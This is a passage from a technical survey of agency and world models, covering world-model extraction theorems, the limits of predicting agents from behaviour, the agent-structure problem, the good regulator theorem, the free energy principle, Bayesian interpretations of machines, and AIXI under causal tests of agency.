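The errors hardly fall beyond a depth of about 100, probably because the procedure has by then recovered nearly everything the agents had learned. A record of 10,000 steps contains an average of 100 trials of each action in each state. If five results are equally likely, their observed frequencies after 100 trials differ from the true probabilities by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the remaining error.

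But these agents explicitly learnt a model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model from an agent known to have one, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents built without a model acquire one.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

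If the robot sometimes chooses its arm at random, the researcher looks for the point where the more likely choice changes. This works only if the failure rate is below one half. A robot that always tossed a coin would pick the better alternative half the time, and the researcher could learn nothing from its choices. Random choices also weaken the guarantee. With 100 attempts at the door and a failure rate of 0.2, the maximum error is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic robot.

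The extension to hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually make its 100 attempts at the door, and the goal sets no time limit. The robot needs knowledge only for its first movement, when it chooses which result to aim for, and it may achieve the goal without finding out.

Cifuentes points out that this depends on how the goals are worded. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the robot needs to know how often the door really opens. If they referred only to what the robot observes, and the robot always observed the same thing, it could be optimal without knowing anything about the door. A penalty for taking longer might also make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

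Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Written out, "at most 30 successes in 100 attempts" is a list of more than $10^{25}$ alternative sequences. The new proof uses goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens on the next attempt" or "it stays shut on the next $s$ attempts". An optimal robot chooses the second when $s = 3$, since $0.7^3 = 0.34$ is more than the 0.3 probability of opening, but not when $s = 4$, since $0.7^4 = 0.24$ is less. From these two choices, a researcher can work out that the probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. Longer sequences narrow the range.

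### Is a recoverable model a model the agent uses?

The term "world model" can refer to very different things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learnt representation that captures some of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

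Suppose a lookup table lists the right action for every goal and every history. The extraction procedure would recover accurate probabilities from the table, even though looking up an entry involves no prediction. Filling in the table would still require that information, and so would any training process that produces an equally good policy. This supports the paper's claim that training can't produce a general agent without teaching it how its environment works, but it leaves open how the agent represents what it has learnt.

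Another possible objection is that the result depends heavily on the goals used in the proof. Choosing correctly between "at most 30" and "more than 30" amounts to knowing whether the door opens on more than about 30% of pushes. An agent that makes all such choices well has in effect answered many questions about probabilities, so it is less surprising that its policy contains the answers. A robot could be excellent at cleaning and fetching but poor at these choices, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it. Richens and colleagues think that other sets of simple tasks would also work, and leave identifying them to future work.

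The procedure has an advantage over the usual way of looking for world models, which is to train a second program, called a probe, to read them from a network's internal activity. Some of the knowledge a probe seems to find may come from the probe itself. The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and environment and receives only the policy, so any facts it recovers about the door must come from the robot.

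Showing that an agent uses a world model requires looking inside the agent. Richens and Everitt cite an experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the language model's internal activity. When they altered it, the predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training data. This is good evidence that the language model uses a world model, at least of the state of the board. But Richens and colleagues warn that it would be circular to make such consistency a condition for having a world model, because an agent that responds well to such changes must already have something like a causal model.

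The procedure recovers an approximation of the environment's real probabilities because Richens and colleagues measure success in the real environment. If the agent instead plans nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, which may be mistaken, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. It can also underestimate the knowledge of an agent that knows its environment well but plans badly.

### Predicting what an agent will do elsewhere

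If an agent's behaviour reveals its model of the world, a safety researcher might hope to use that model to predict the agent's behaviour in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this is possible. They assume that the agent has a causal model and chooses whatever is best according to it. They also assume grounding, which means that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where researchers have observed the agent.

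The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients already have the better blood pressure. All of these patients recover with A, and half recover with B. The hospital now wants to use the system on patients who take another drug that gives them all the better blood pressure, and it wants to know which treatment the system will choose.

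The observations settle the matter only for the 40%. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure, and the AI's model could contain anything about them. The limits follow by adding up the groups:

| Treatment | Known recoveries | Known failures | Unknown | Possible recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0% | 60% | 40% to 100% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 60% | 20% to 80% |

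By the AI's own estimates, then, A could be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than B to 80 points better. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the observations but imply different best treatments, so no amount of further data of the same kind would show which treatment is better.

The prediction would be easier if the new conditions were closer to the old ones. If 90% of patients already had the better blood pressure, and responded in the same proportions, A's recovery rate would be at least 90% and B's at most 55%. A researcher could then be sure the AI would choose A. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, and not what, a researcher can't rule out any decision from its past behaviour.

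This is compatible with the causal theorem, under which someone can recover a complete model only if they know the agent's choices under every local change, including the one that fixes everyone's blood pressure. To learn these choices, one could describe each change to the AI and ask what it would do. A language model can take such descriptions, but its answers are useful only if they match what it would do if the change were real.

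The predictions also depend on knowing what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues consider that it may have learnt to pursue something correlated with recovery instead of recovery itself. If patients who recover also score well by the AI's own standard at least 90% of the time, the range for A widens to anywhere from 64 points worse than B to 82 points better. Without an assumption about how recovery relates to the AI's standard, its behaviour places no limit on how strongly it might prefer either treatment.

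Some of an AI's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even under the original assumptions. One example is its belief about whether its own decisions are fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well had she belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with the AI believing that the group makes no difference and with it believing that the group makes a large difference.

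## Deriving agents from a system's structure

The world-model theorems assume an agent that is already separated from its environment, and they don't show that it plans or that anything inside it represents a goal. Other researchers have tried to derive more from weaker assumptions. Some start from behaviour and ask what kind of machinery could produce it. Others start from the dynamics of a whole system (the rule by which its state changes over time) and look for parts that act as if they had beliefs or goals.

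### From behaviour to architecture

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. A chess program that searches through possible moves behaves like an agent because of how it is built. Garrabrant's question is whether everything that behaves like an agent must be built in some similar way. *Agent structure problem*, a short summary of the topic, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture" that the answer is probably yes.

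Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, described a theorem he hopes for. It would show that a system that reliably pushes distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process. The probability would approach 1 as the system becomes larger or steers more strongly. This would be a selection theorem, a result showing that systems selected for a certain kind of behaviour will have a certain structure. Wentworth uses "search" to mean a fairly self-contained component that the rest of the system uses only through a narrow channel, rather than a procedure that tries every possible action.

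The word "reliably" is important. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm with one sensor and one switch. One reader of the post imagined a hostile civilisation trying to cool the room, in which case the thermostat would have to anticipate strategies it had never met. Other readers looked for counterexamples. A computer with a prewritten attack on a security flaw can take over machines across the internet without modelling anything, but it stops working once someone fixes the flaw. Natural selection is harder to dismiss, since it has shaped much of the planet's surface and it is unclear whether it has a world model or a search process in the intended sense.

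One reader objected that modelling and planning need not be separate components. A program could improve its plan in small steps, checking it against a few sampled possible worlds each time, without ever storing an overall model of the world. It would eventually reach the same plan as a program with a separate model, but would use more computation. If so, either the theorem can hold only for systems that use computation efficiently, or it needs a looser definition of containing a model.

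Alex Altair led a team that worked on the problem in early 2024. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets out what a theorem would need:

- a varied class of environments, and a class of policies that can run in all of them
- a measure of how well a policy performs across the environments after $t$ steps
- the length of a policy's description
- a degree of agent structure, $\text{struct}(\pi)$, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent

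Agent structure here means a world model that learns from observations, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values used to choose between those results. The environments have to be varied because simple rules work in simple environments. For instance, following the left-hand wall solves every maze without loops.

Now discard every policy that falls more than $\delta$ short of ideal performance or takes more than $n$ bits to describe. The hoped-for theorem says that each remaining policy satisfies

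$$\text{struct}(\pi) \ge 1 - \varepsilon(t, \delta, n)$$

where $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as the policies run for longer and their shortfall gets smaller. The limit $n$ must be at least the length of a real agent's description, or there may be no good policies left.

### The giant lookup table

The limit on length is meant to exclude giant lookup tables, which can copy any agent's behavior for a finite time without containing a model, planner or values. Such a table needs a row for every sequence of observations it might receive. If each observation is a single bit, there are over a billion possible sequences of 30 observations, and each further observation doubles the number.

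Alfred Harwood made this argument exact in 2025, in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. Suppose a table contains $N$ entries, counting inputs and outputs, and the $i$-th distinct entry appears $n_i$ times. Even with the best possible compression, the table takes at least

$$\sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{N}{n_i} \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a program 1,500 bits long gives the right answer to 100 test questions, and all the questions and answers are different. A table would have 200 entries and take at least $200 \log_2 200 \approx 1{,}529$ bits, so the program can't be a table.

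A policy that isn't a pure lookup table could still combine a table with calculation. For example, a program can find the square of a number's last digit by calculating the digit and then looking up its square in a ten-row table. The wall-following rule is very short and contains no table. Excluding pure tables therefore leaves a great many policies that aren't agents, and Harwood calls his result a "very weak" selection theorem.

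Garrabrant had suggested another answer to the lookup table. Perhaps the only practical way to fill in a good one is to run something with an agent's architecture, which would then be part of the table's history. Kenton and colleagues similarly treat a thermostat together with its designers. Garrabrant's answer makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for inspecting a finished AI system, since the agent it implies may no longer exist.

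Altair's team did not prove the main theorem. Altair says that it isn't even a conjecture yet, because the performance measure and the degree of structure are undefined, and that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page last edited in March 2026, presents it as an open question. A weaker result on Altair's list is that successful policies contain a model of their environment. The world-model theorems are versions of this result, proved in their own settings.

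### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem covers only regulators that are "maximally simple among all optimal regulators", as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) puts it, so it settles less of the question than the title suggests. A regulator is optimal here if it gives the outcome the lowest possible entropy, or unpredictability.

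Suppose a regulator sets a room's heating after seeing whether the night is freezing, cool or mild. The room is 20°C every morning if the regulator runs two heaters on freezing nights, one on cool nights and none on mild nights. Either heater will do on cool nights, so a regulator that picks one by tossing a coin is optimal, but the kind of night doesn't determine what it does. The simplest optimal regulators always use the same heater on cool nights, so each kind of night leads to exactly one response. In the theorem, "model" means only this correspondence between kinds of night and responses.

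Such a model can be as simple as a list with three entries, and it doesn't have to predict anything. The regulator in the theorem also sees the full state of the system, which real agents rarely do. Low entropy measures constancy rather than success, so a room that is always 5°C scores as well as one that is always 20°C.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out that Conant and Ashby showed only that some good regulators are models. They also note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that do their tasks with no apparent model. They prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, including those with limited sensors, but to do so they change what it means to have a model.

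A thermostat illustrates how their theorem works. Suppose the room warms by one degree a minute while the thermostat is heating and otherwise cools by one degree. The thermostat turns the heat on if it then reads 19°C or less, turns it off at 21°C or more, and makes no change at 20°C. Once started at 19°C with the heat on, the pair repeats the same four combinations forever:

$$(\text{on}, 19) \to (\text{on}, 20) \to (\text{off}, 21) \to (\text{off}, 20) \to (\text{on}, 19)$$

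If the goal is to stay between 19°C and 21°C, the thermostat always meets it. Within this cycle, the heat is on only when the room is at 19°C or 20°C, so an observer can say that a thermostat that is heating "believes" the temperature is one of those two. When it is off, it "believes" the temperature is 20°C or 21°C. These beliefs change sensibly. After a minute of heating, the room could be at 20°C or 21°C, and a reading settles which. If it is 21°C, the thermostat switches off, into a state whose belief includes 21°C. If it is 20°C, the thermostat keeps heating, in a state whose belief includes 20°C. The new belief may be vaguer than the evidence allows, which Virgo and colleagues treat as forgetting.

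They prove that this recipe works whenever a regulator and its environment have a set of joint states that they never leave and that all satisfy the goal. An observer can then attribute beliefs to the regulator that update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The converse is also true. The proof is short because, as they acknowledge, the beliefs are the set of joint states written in another form.

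The theorem therefore covers even a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the beliefs attributed to it never change. Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models are trivial, and they don't share Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designing a regulator should start with building a model.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives a probabilistic result instead of a certain one. Let $\Delta$ be the number of bits by which a regulator shortens the simplest description of what the world does, and $M$ the number of bits of information the regulator and the world share. Given the observed record, the probability of any particular regulator-world pair is at most a constant times $2^{M-\Delta}$. If $\Delta$ is 30 and $M$ is 10, this bound is about a millionth of the constant, so strong regulation makes a pair that shares little information very unlikely. Sharing information is still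 much less than having a belief, since a photograph also shares plenty of information with the room it shows.

### Systems that return to a target

The results above separate the regulator or policy from its surroundings in advance. Alex Flint avoided this in his 2020 essay *The Ground of Optimization*. He defined an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. A room with a working thermostat qualifies, as does a building site with its builders. A satellite in orbit doesn't, because it follows a new orbit if something knocks it off course.

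The definition applies to the whole system, so nobody has to decide whether the builders' tools belong to the agent or the environment. It gives a target and a measure of robustness, which is how large a disturbance the system can recover from. But a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also qualifies. The definition doesn't identify a part that does the steering, or specify whether that part knows anything.

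### Markov blankets and the free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a way to find both a boundary and beliefs in a system's dynamics. According to his free energy principle, anything that persists and has a boundary will look as if it is inferring what lies outside it. The boundary is a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside from the outside.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, reconstruct the original argument step by step. It starts with a system that changes partly at random and has a stable long-run distribution $p$ over its states. Its variables fall into four groups: external ($x$), sensory ($s$), active ($a$) and internal ($i$). The sensory and active variables form the blanket. The argument then attaches to each internal state a probability distribution $q$ over the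 external variables, and describes the motion of the internal and active variables as a descent on a quantity called free energy:

$$F = -\ln p(s,a,i) + D\bigl[q(x \mid i)\,\|\,p(x \mid s,a,i)\bigr]$$

The first term measures how unusual the present state is. The second measures how far the distribution $q$ is from the correct conclusion about the outside world. If the second term is zero, the internal state encodes that conclusion, and the system appears to perform Bayesian inference.

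Biehl and colleagues found that different papers define the blanket in two ways that aren't equivalent. The first definition requires that the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket. The second requires that the inside provide no further information about the outside once the state of the blanket is known. Their counterexamples are systems of equations, but a device with a memory can also meet the first definition and not the second. Suppose rain and dry weather are equally likely, a sensor reports correctly whether it is raining 80% of the time, and the device remembers the previous reading. The rain affects the device only through the sensor. But if the sensor now reports rain, and the weather hasn't changed since the last reading, the probability of rain is 0.94 if the device remembers a report of rain and 0.5 if it remembers a dry one. The memory therefore provides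 information about the weather that the sensor's current reading doesn't.

The critique also covers systems that meet both definitions. Biehl and colleagues prove by counterexample that the step that introduces free energy is wrong as stated. Even where that step holds, the argument shows only that the second term stops changing in certain directions, not that it is zero. A later version adds assumptions under which the sensory variables no longer affect the internal ones directly, so it is doubtful whether they should be called sensory. Biehl and colleagues say that these problems don't rule out the general idea. The problems also don't affect work that assumes from the start that an agent minimises free energy.

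Defenders have replied mainly to a different complaint, that many interesting systems have no blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) answers a 2021 critique by Raja and colleagues by citing work in which the probability of finding a "soft" blanket, one that lets some influence through, approaches 1 as systems gain variables. This weakens the complaint, but if nearly every large system has a blanket, finding one is hardly evidence of an agent. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) gives evidence against blankets being so common in two standard models of systems away from equilibrium, a class that includes living things.

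Critics also mentioned flames and organisms, whose boundaries move and whose matter is constantly replaced. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes this problem to an earlier focus on static blankets and proposes blankets that can change over time. That would help to find objects, but a method that can detect a flame still needs something else to distinguish it from an agent.

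### When a machine can count as a reasoner

In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) take the boundary between a machine and its environment as given and ask when it makes sense to treat the machine's internal states as beliefs. The machine has a set of states, a set of possible inputs, and a rule for moving from one state to the next. An interpretation adds a model of how some hidden cause produces the inputs and a map that assigns to each state of the machine a belief about that cause.

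The map has to respect Bayes' rule. Suppose the machine is in state $y$, receives input $s$ and moves to state $y'$. Write $b_y(h)$ for the probability that state $y$ assigns to the hidden cause $h$. If the cause doesn't change over time, an interpretation is consistent when

$$b_y(h)\, P(s \mid h) = P_y(s)\, b_{y'}(h)$$

for every cause and every move the machine can make. $P_y(s)$ is the probability of the input according to the beliefs in state $y$.

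One of their examples is a machine with three states, which can be pictured as a lamp that is blank, red or blue. A blank lamp takes on the colour of the first signal it receives, red or blue. Further signals of that colour leave it unchanged, but a signal of the other colour makes it change at random. The lamp can be interpreted as reasoning about an object of unknown colour, on the assumption that signals always match the object. Under this interpretation, a blank lamp represents a probability of one half for each colour, and a coloured lamp represents certainty that the object is that colour.

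| Lamp before | Signal | Hidden colour | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Red | Red | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 |
| Blank | Red | Blue | 0.5 × 0 | 0.5 × 0 |
| Red | Red | Red | 1 × 1 | 1 × 1 |
| Red | Red | Blue | 0 × 0 | 1 × 0 |
| Red | Blue | Red | 1 × 0 | 0 × anything |
| Red | Blue | Blue | 0 × 1 | 0 × anything |

The two sides agree in every row, and the remaining cases follow by symmetry. In the last two rows, the lamp receives a signal that had probability zero under the belief attributed to it. Bayes' rule doesn't specify a belief after such a signal, so the condition allows the lamp to do anything. The condition does exclude other machines. If a blank lamp turned red after a blue signal, the left side for a red object would be 0.5 × 0 and the right side would be 0.5 × 1, so this interpretation would fail.

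### One machine, many beliefs

A machine that passes the test usually has several valid interpretations. For example, one can interpret a counter that goes up by one for heads and down by one for tails as working out which of two coins is being tossed, one that lands heads 75% of the time or one that lands tails 75% of the time. Coins with a 90% bias work equally well. The table gives the probability that the counter assigns to the coin that favours heads.

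| Counter shows | Coins with a 75% bias | Coins with a 90% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

Both columns satisfy the condition exactly, because each head multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, 3 in one and 9 in the other. Any other bias would also satisfy it.

The interpretations can also differ in kind. A machine that counts heads and tails separately can be interpreted as reasoning about a coin that might have any bias. Under this interpretation, after three heads and one tail, it gives a probability of 0.67 to heads on the next toss. The same machine in the same state gives 0.70 if it is interpreted as using only the difference between its counts to infer which of two coins is being tossed, one with a 75% bias towards heads and the other with a 75% bias towards tails. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's dynamics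 can't determine which interpretation is correct, although its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history might.

Other machines have only trivial interpretations, in which every state has the same belief. This happens in machines with separate states, like the lamp, if every input could take the machine from any state to any other, however small the probability. Real hardware may always have a tiny chance of a fault that causes such a change, so the condition, read strictly, could rule out beliefs in almost any physical device. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning, but they don't give one.

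### From reasoner to agent

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions to the reasoner. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem with a hidden state, actions that may affect it, and rewards. A machine solves a POMDP under some interpretation if its beliefs about the hidden state are consistent and each of its outputs is the best action given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as the machine and the decision problem together.

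Suppose the lamp also presses a button of its own colour when it is red or blue, and does nothing when blank. Let a correct press be worth 1, a wrong one −2, and waiting 0. Pressing either button when blank has an expected value of $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 2 = -0.5$, so the lamp does best to wait when blank and press when coloured. The lamp therefore solves the problem and counts as an agent trying to match the object's colour. But one could also assume that signals always show the opposite of the object's colour and that reward comes from pressing the opposite button. The lamp then has reversed beliefs and a reversed goal, but behaves in exactly the same way.

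This definition doesn't depend on the lamp's real surroundings. If the lamp were connected to a source of random signals and its buttons did nothing, its reasoning would still be consistent, though its beliefs would be wrong. Biehl and Virgo see this as an advantage over the free energy principle, which in its original form derives a system's model from its true environment and so doesn't allow that model to be wrong. They also contrast their approach with that of Kenton and colleagues, whose definition considers how a system was created. The lamp would keep pressing the same buttons if their effects changed, so by itself it would fail the causal test.

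Biehl and Virgo's work complements universal reinforcement learning. Like the method of Orseau and colleagues, it inverts AIXI, starting from a machine and deriving the priors and rewards that would justify what the machine does. But Biehl and Virgo need to know the machine's internal workings, which are often unavailable or hard to interpret. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) removes this requirement by interpreting only the machine's observable behaviour.

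### What the observer still supplies

The approaches differ in how much they assume and in which parts of an agent they deliver.

| Approach | What the researcher supplies | What comes out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-structure theorem | Interface, environments, performance measure | World model, planner and values | Definition of structure, and a proof |
| Conant and Ashby | Regulator, system and outcome | A fixed response to each state | Beliefs and planning |
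| Virgo and colleagues on regulators | Boundary, goal and a set of successful states | Beliefs, possibly trivial | Planning |
| Flint's optimising systems | The system's possible states | A target and its robustness | Boundary, beliefs and planning |
| Free energy principle | Long-run distribution and four groups of variables | A boundary, and beliefs if the argument can be repaired | A sound general derivation |
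| Virgo and colleagues on reasoners | Boundary, model and map to beliefs | A test of whether the beliefs are consistent | Actions and goals |
| Biehl and Virgo | Boundary, decision problem and map to beliefs | A test of whether beliefs, goals and actions fit together | A way to choose between interpretations |

Virgo and colleagues (2025) suggest three possible ways to remove the observer. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and way of achieving it at once. Another is to give each interpretation a numerical score, which would involve measures like those of MacDermott and colleagues or Orseau and colleagues. The third is to treat a system's continued existence as its basic goal, as some theories of life do. This would suit a bacterium better than a Go program, which does nothing to keep itself running.

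## Applying the definitions to the same systems

Five systems show where the approaches differ: the rock that blocks a pipe, the thermostat, a go-playing network with frozen weights, a language model that acts through typed commands, and AIXI. The table below uses MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which is how much better one can predict a system by assuming it has a certain goal. The last column lists the beliefs, goals or planning that a researcher can derive from the system's structure or behaviour.

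| System | Legg-Hutter score | Causal test | Goal-directedness | Structural derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Very low | Not an agent | Full marks in one pipe, zero if pipe sizes vary | Trivial beliefs |
| Thermostat | Very low | Only together with its designers | Full marks for keeping the room warm | Beliefs about temperature, no planning |
| Frozen go network | Very low | Only together with its training | High for winning | Nothing proved |
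| Language-model agent | Probably higher, but unknown | Depends on what counts as its policy | Depends on the goal | A world model, if it is competent at enough goals |
| AIXI | Highest, on its own reference machine | Depends on when the world changes | High for reward, once it has learnt | World model, planner and values, by construction |

Kenton and colleagues themselves judge whether the rock, the thermostat and trained policies are agents under the causal definition. AIXI's top score follows from how the score is defined, and the attribution of beliefs to the thermostat rests on a theorem about regulators by Virgo and colleagues. Most of the other entries, including the causal verdict on AIXI, are inferences from the published definitions, so they carry less weight.

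### Why the verdicts differ

The approaches disagree most about the go network. Like Deep Blue, it has a very low Legg-Hutter score, but assuming that it wants to win helps a great deal in predicting its moves. An empty board has 361 possible first moves, so a perfect prediction of the first move would provide 8.5 bits of information. If the rules were changed so that the player with less territory won, the network would keep playing as before, so it fails the causal test, although a network trained under the new rules would play differently.

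These conclusions are compatible because they are useful for different purposes. Someone about to play against the network needs to predict its moves, someone planning to change the rules needs to know whether it will adapt, and someone choosing a general-purpose assistant needs to know how well it performs other tasks.

The thermostat behaves like the copycat in the earlier scoring example, which always pressed the button that matched the lamp. An ordinary heater is like the environment that rewards matching, and a heater rewired to cool the room is like the one that rewards the opposite. The choice of reference machine can therefore determine whether a thermostat scores higher than one with its switch reversed. The thermostat gets the maximum goal-directedness score with either heater, as does the mouse that always avoids the cheese. Of these approaches, only the causal test depends on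 whether the thermostat changes its behaviour after the rewiring.

The language model's weights are frozen too, but its output depends on everything in its context. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) describes how training can produce networks whose predictions adapt to context while their parameters stay fixed. To give such a model a Legg-Hutter score, someone would have to decide how to write percepts as text and what to do when the history outgrows the context window. If the model loses the start of the history, it may also lose what it learnt from that part.

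### AIXI under the causal test

AIXI is like the language model in this respect. As Wyeth and Hutter put it, nothing that happens in the environment overwrites AIXI's policy, but its actions can adapt to the percepts it receives. AIXI calculates its policy from the universal mixture, without using the real environment. If "policy" means the whole rule for responding to histories, replacing one environment with another never changes it, and AIXI fails the causal test as the go network does.

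But Kenton and colleagues' version for repeated play measures only how the system acts once learning has settled. In the earlier environment L, only the left button gives a reward, and in R, only the right one does. AIXI initially favours L, so it starts by pressing left in both. In L it keeps pressing left. In R it gets no reward in the first round and presses right from then on. An experimenter who looks only at later rounds will find that AIXI has adapted.

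The result therefore depends on whether AIXI receives evidence of the change while it can still act on it.

| Change to the buttons | AIXI's response |
|---|---|
| They are reversed from the start | It adapts from round 2 |
| They are reversed from the start, and the first press settles every later reward | None, because it presses left either way |
| They are reversed after 50 rounds | It can adapt once a press of left has failed |
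| They are reversed in the last round only | None |

In the third case, the universal mixture already contains environments that behave like L for 50 rounds and like R afterwards. They start with less weight than L because their programs also have to specify when the switch happens. When pressing left stops producing reward, L's weight falls to zero and theirs grows. AIXI might still press left again, since the mixture also contains environments in which the failure happens only once.

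Even an AIXI that adapts can fail another part of the causal test, which requires the response to disappear when the system's choices no longer have any effect. Suppose AIXI gives a little weight to two further environments in which the buttons do nothing, one where the reward is always 1 and one where it is always 0. In the first, AIXI presses left, gets a reward at once, and keeps pressing left, so it never finds out that right would give the same reward. In the second, it tries left, then right, and concludes that the choice doesn't matter. If it breaks ties in favour of right, it presses right from then on.

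AIXI then behaves differently in two environments where its choice makes no difference, so the discovery procedure wouldn't label the choice a decision. Kenton and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that an agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way. AIXI does break ties in a fixed way, but in the first environment it hasn't learned that its options are tied.

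The two definitions differ most on an AIXI with a dogmatic prior. If the dogma is to press left forever, and doing so yields even a little reward, this AIXI never presses anything else. Like the rock, it never adapts, so it fails the causal test even though it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score on its own reference machine.

If AIXI counts as an agent because it adapts during its life, a language model's adaptation within its context should count in the same way, since both apply a fixed rule to a growing history. The go network, by contrast, responds only to the board position it receives, which doesn't show who wins under the new rules.

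### The interaction loop as a causal graph

One can also draw AIXI's interface as a causal graph. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, did this for an agent that is part of its environment. Their graph has a hidden state $s$, which may influence every action and percept. Each action and percept also influences everything that comes later. If $h$ is the history before round $t$, the arrows into that round are

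$$s \to a_t, \qquad h \to a_t, \qquad s \to e_t, \qquad h \to e_t, \qquad a_t \to e_t$$

The arrow from $s$ to $a_t$ makes an action evidence about the hidden state. An agent that uses this evidence predicts the next percept with the first formula below, and one that treats its action as an intervention uses the second:

$$P(e_t \mid h, a_t) = \sum_s P(s \mid h, a_t)\,P(e_t \mid s, h, a_t)$$

$$P(e_t \mid h, \text{do}(a_t)) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(e_t \mid s, h, a_t)$$

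For AIXI, $s$ is the unknown environment. AIXI updates its weights only on percepts, so it uses the second formula. Suwandi explains that the agent's policy depends only on the history, whichever environment is real, so choosing an action provides no evidence about the environment. In the graph, this amounts to deleting the arrow from $s$ to $a_t$. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's mixture as "explicitly causal", in contrast to joint AIXI, which uses the first formula. Universal reinforcement learning therefore treated actions as interventions from the start, though in a different notation.

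The same graph shows why AIXI can pass the causal test. A change in the world's rule for producing percepts affects early percepts, which affect later actions. As with the bandit algorithm, leaving the early rounds out of the model turns this path into a direct arrow from the world's rule to AIXI's later behaviour.

The choice of formula matters in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

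| Choice | Expected money if the choice is evidence | Expected money if the choice is an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | \$990,000 | \$500,000 |
| Both boxes | \$11,000 | \$501,000 |

When an agent makes more than one decision, evidential reasoning splits into two versions, depending on whether the agent treats only its next action or its whole plan as evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten, since petting it would be a sign of infection. The one that treats its whole plan as evidence takes its plan not to pet the kitten as a sign that it isn't infected, so it skips the doctor. The other goes to the doctor. A causal agent goes to the doctor and pets the kitten, because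 petting doesn't cause infection. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal reasoning doesn't split in this way, because planned interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state.

Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by how much utility it gets. By that standard, the evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem and the causal agent does badly in Newcomb's problem. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the causal agent pays \$300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The researchers conclude that neither theory is the final answer for agents that are part of their environment.

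Everitt and colleagues also find that a causal agent's choice depends on how the modeller represents uncertainty, which is another case of a causal verdict depending on the choice of variables. In Newcomb's problem, if the modeller treats the contents of the opaque box as a random outcome that follows the choice, instead of a hidden state that precedes it, the causal agent now takes only the opaque box. This change can leave the probability of every action and percept the same. The researchers know of no general principle for deciding which representation is right.

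### Universal imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) combines a universal mixture with causal interventions but doesn't make reward the agent's goal. Each hypothesis in the mixture is a program that generates a whole history, including the agent's actions and the world's responses, and shorter programs get more weight. Meulemans and colleagues also use a simplicity-weighted mixture over whole histories, but their agent, unlike Ortega's, learns from its own actions.

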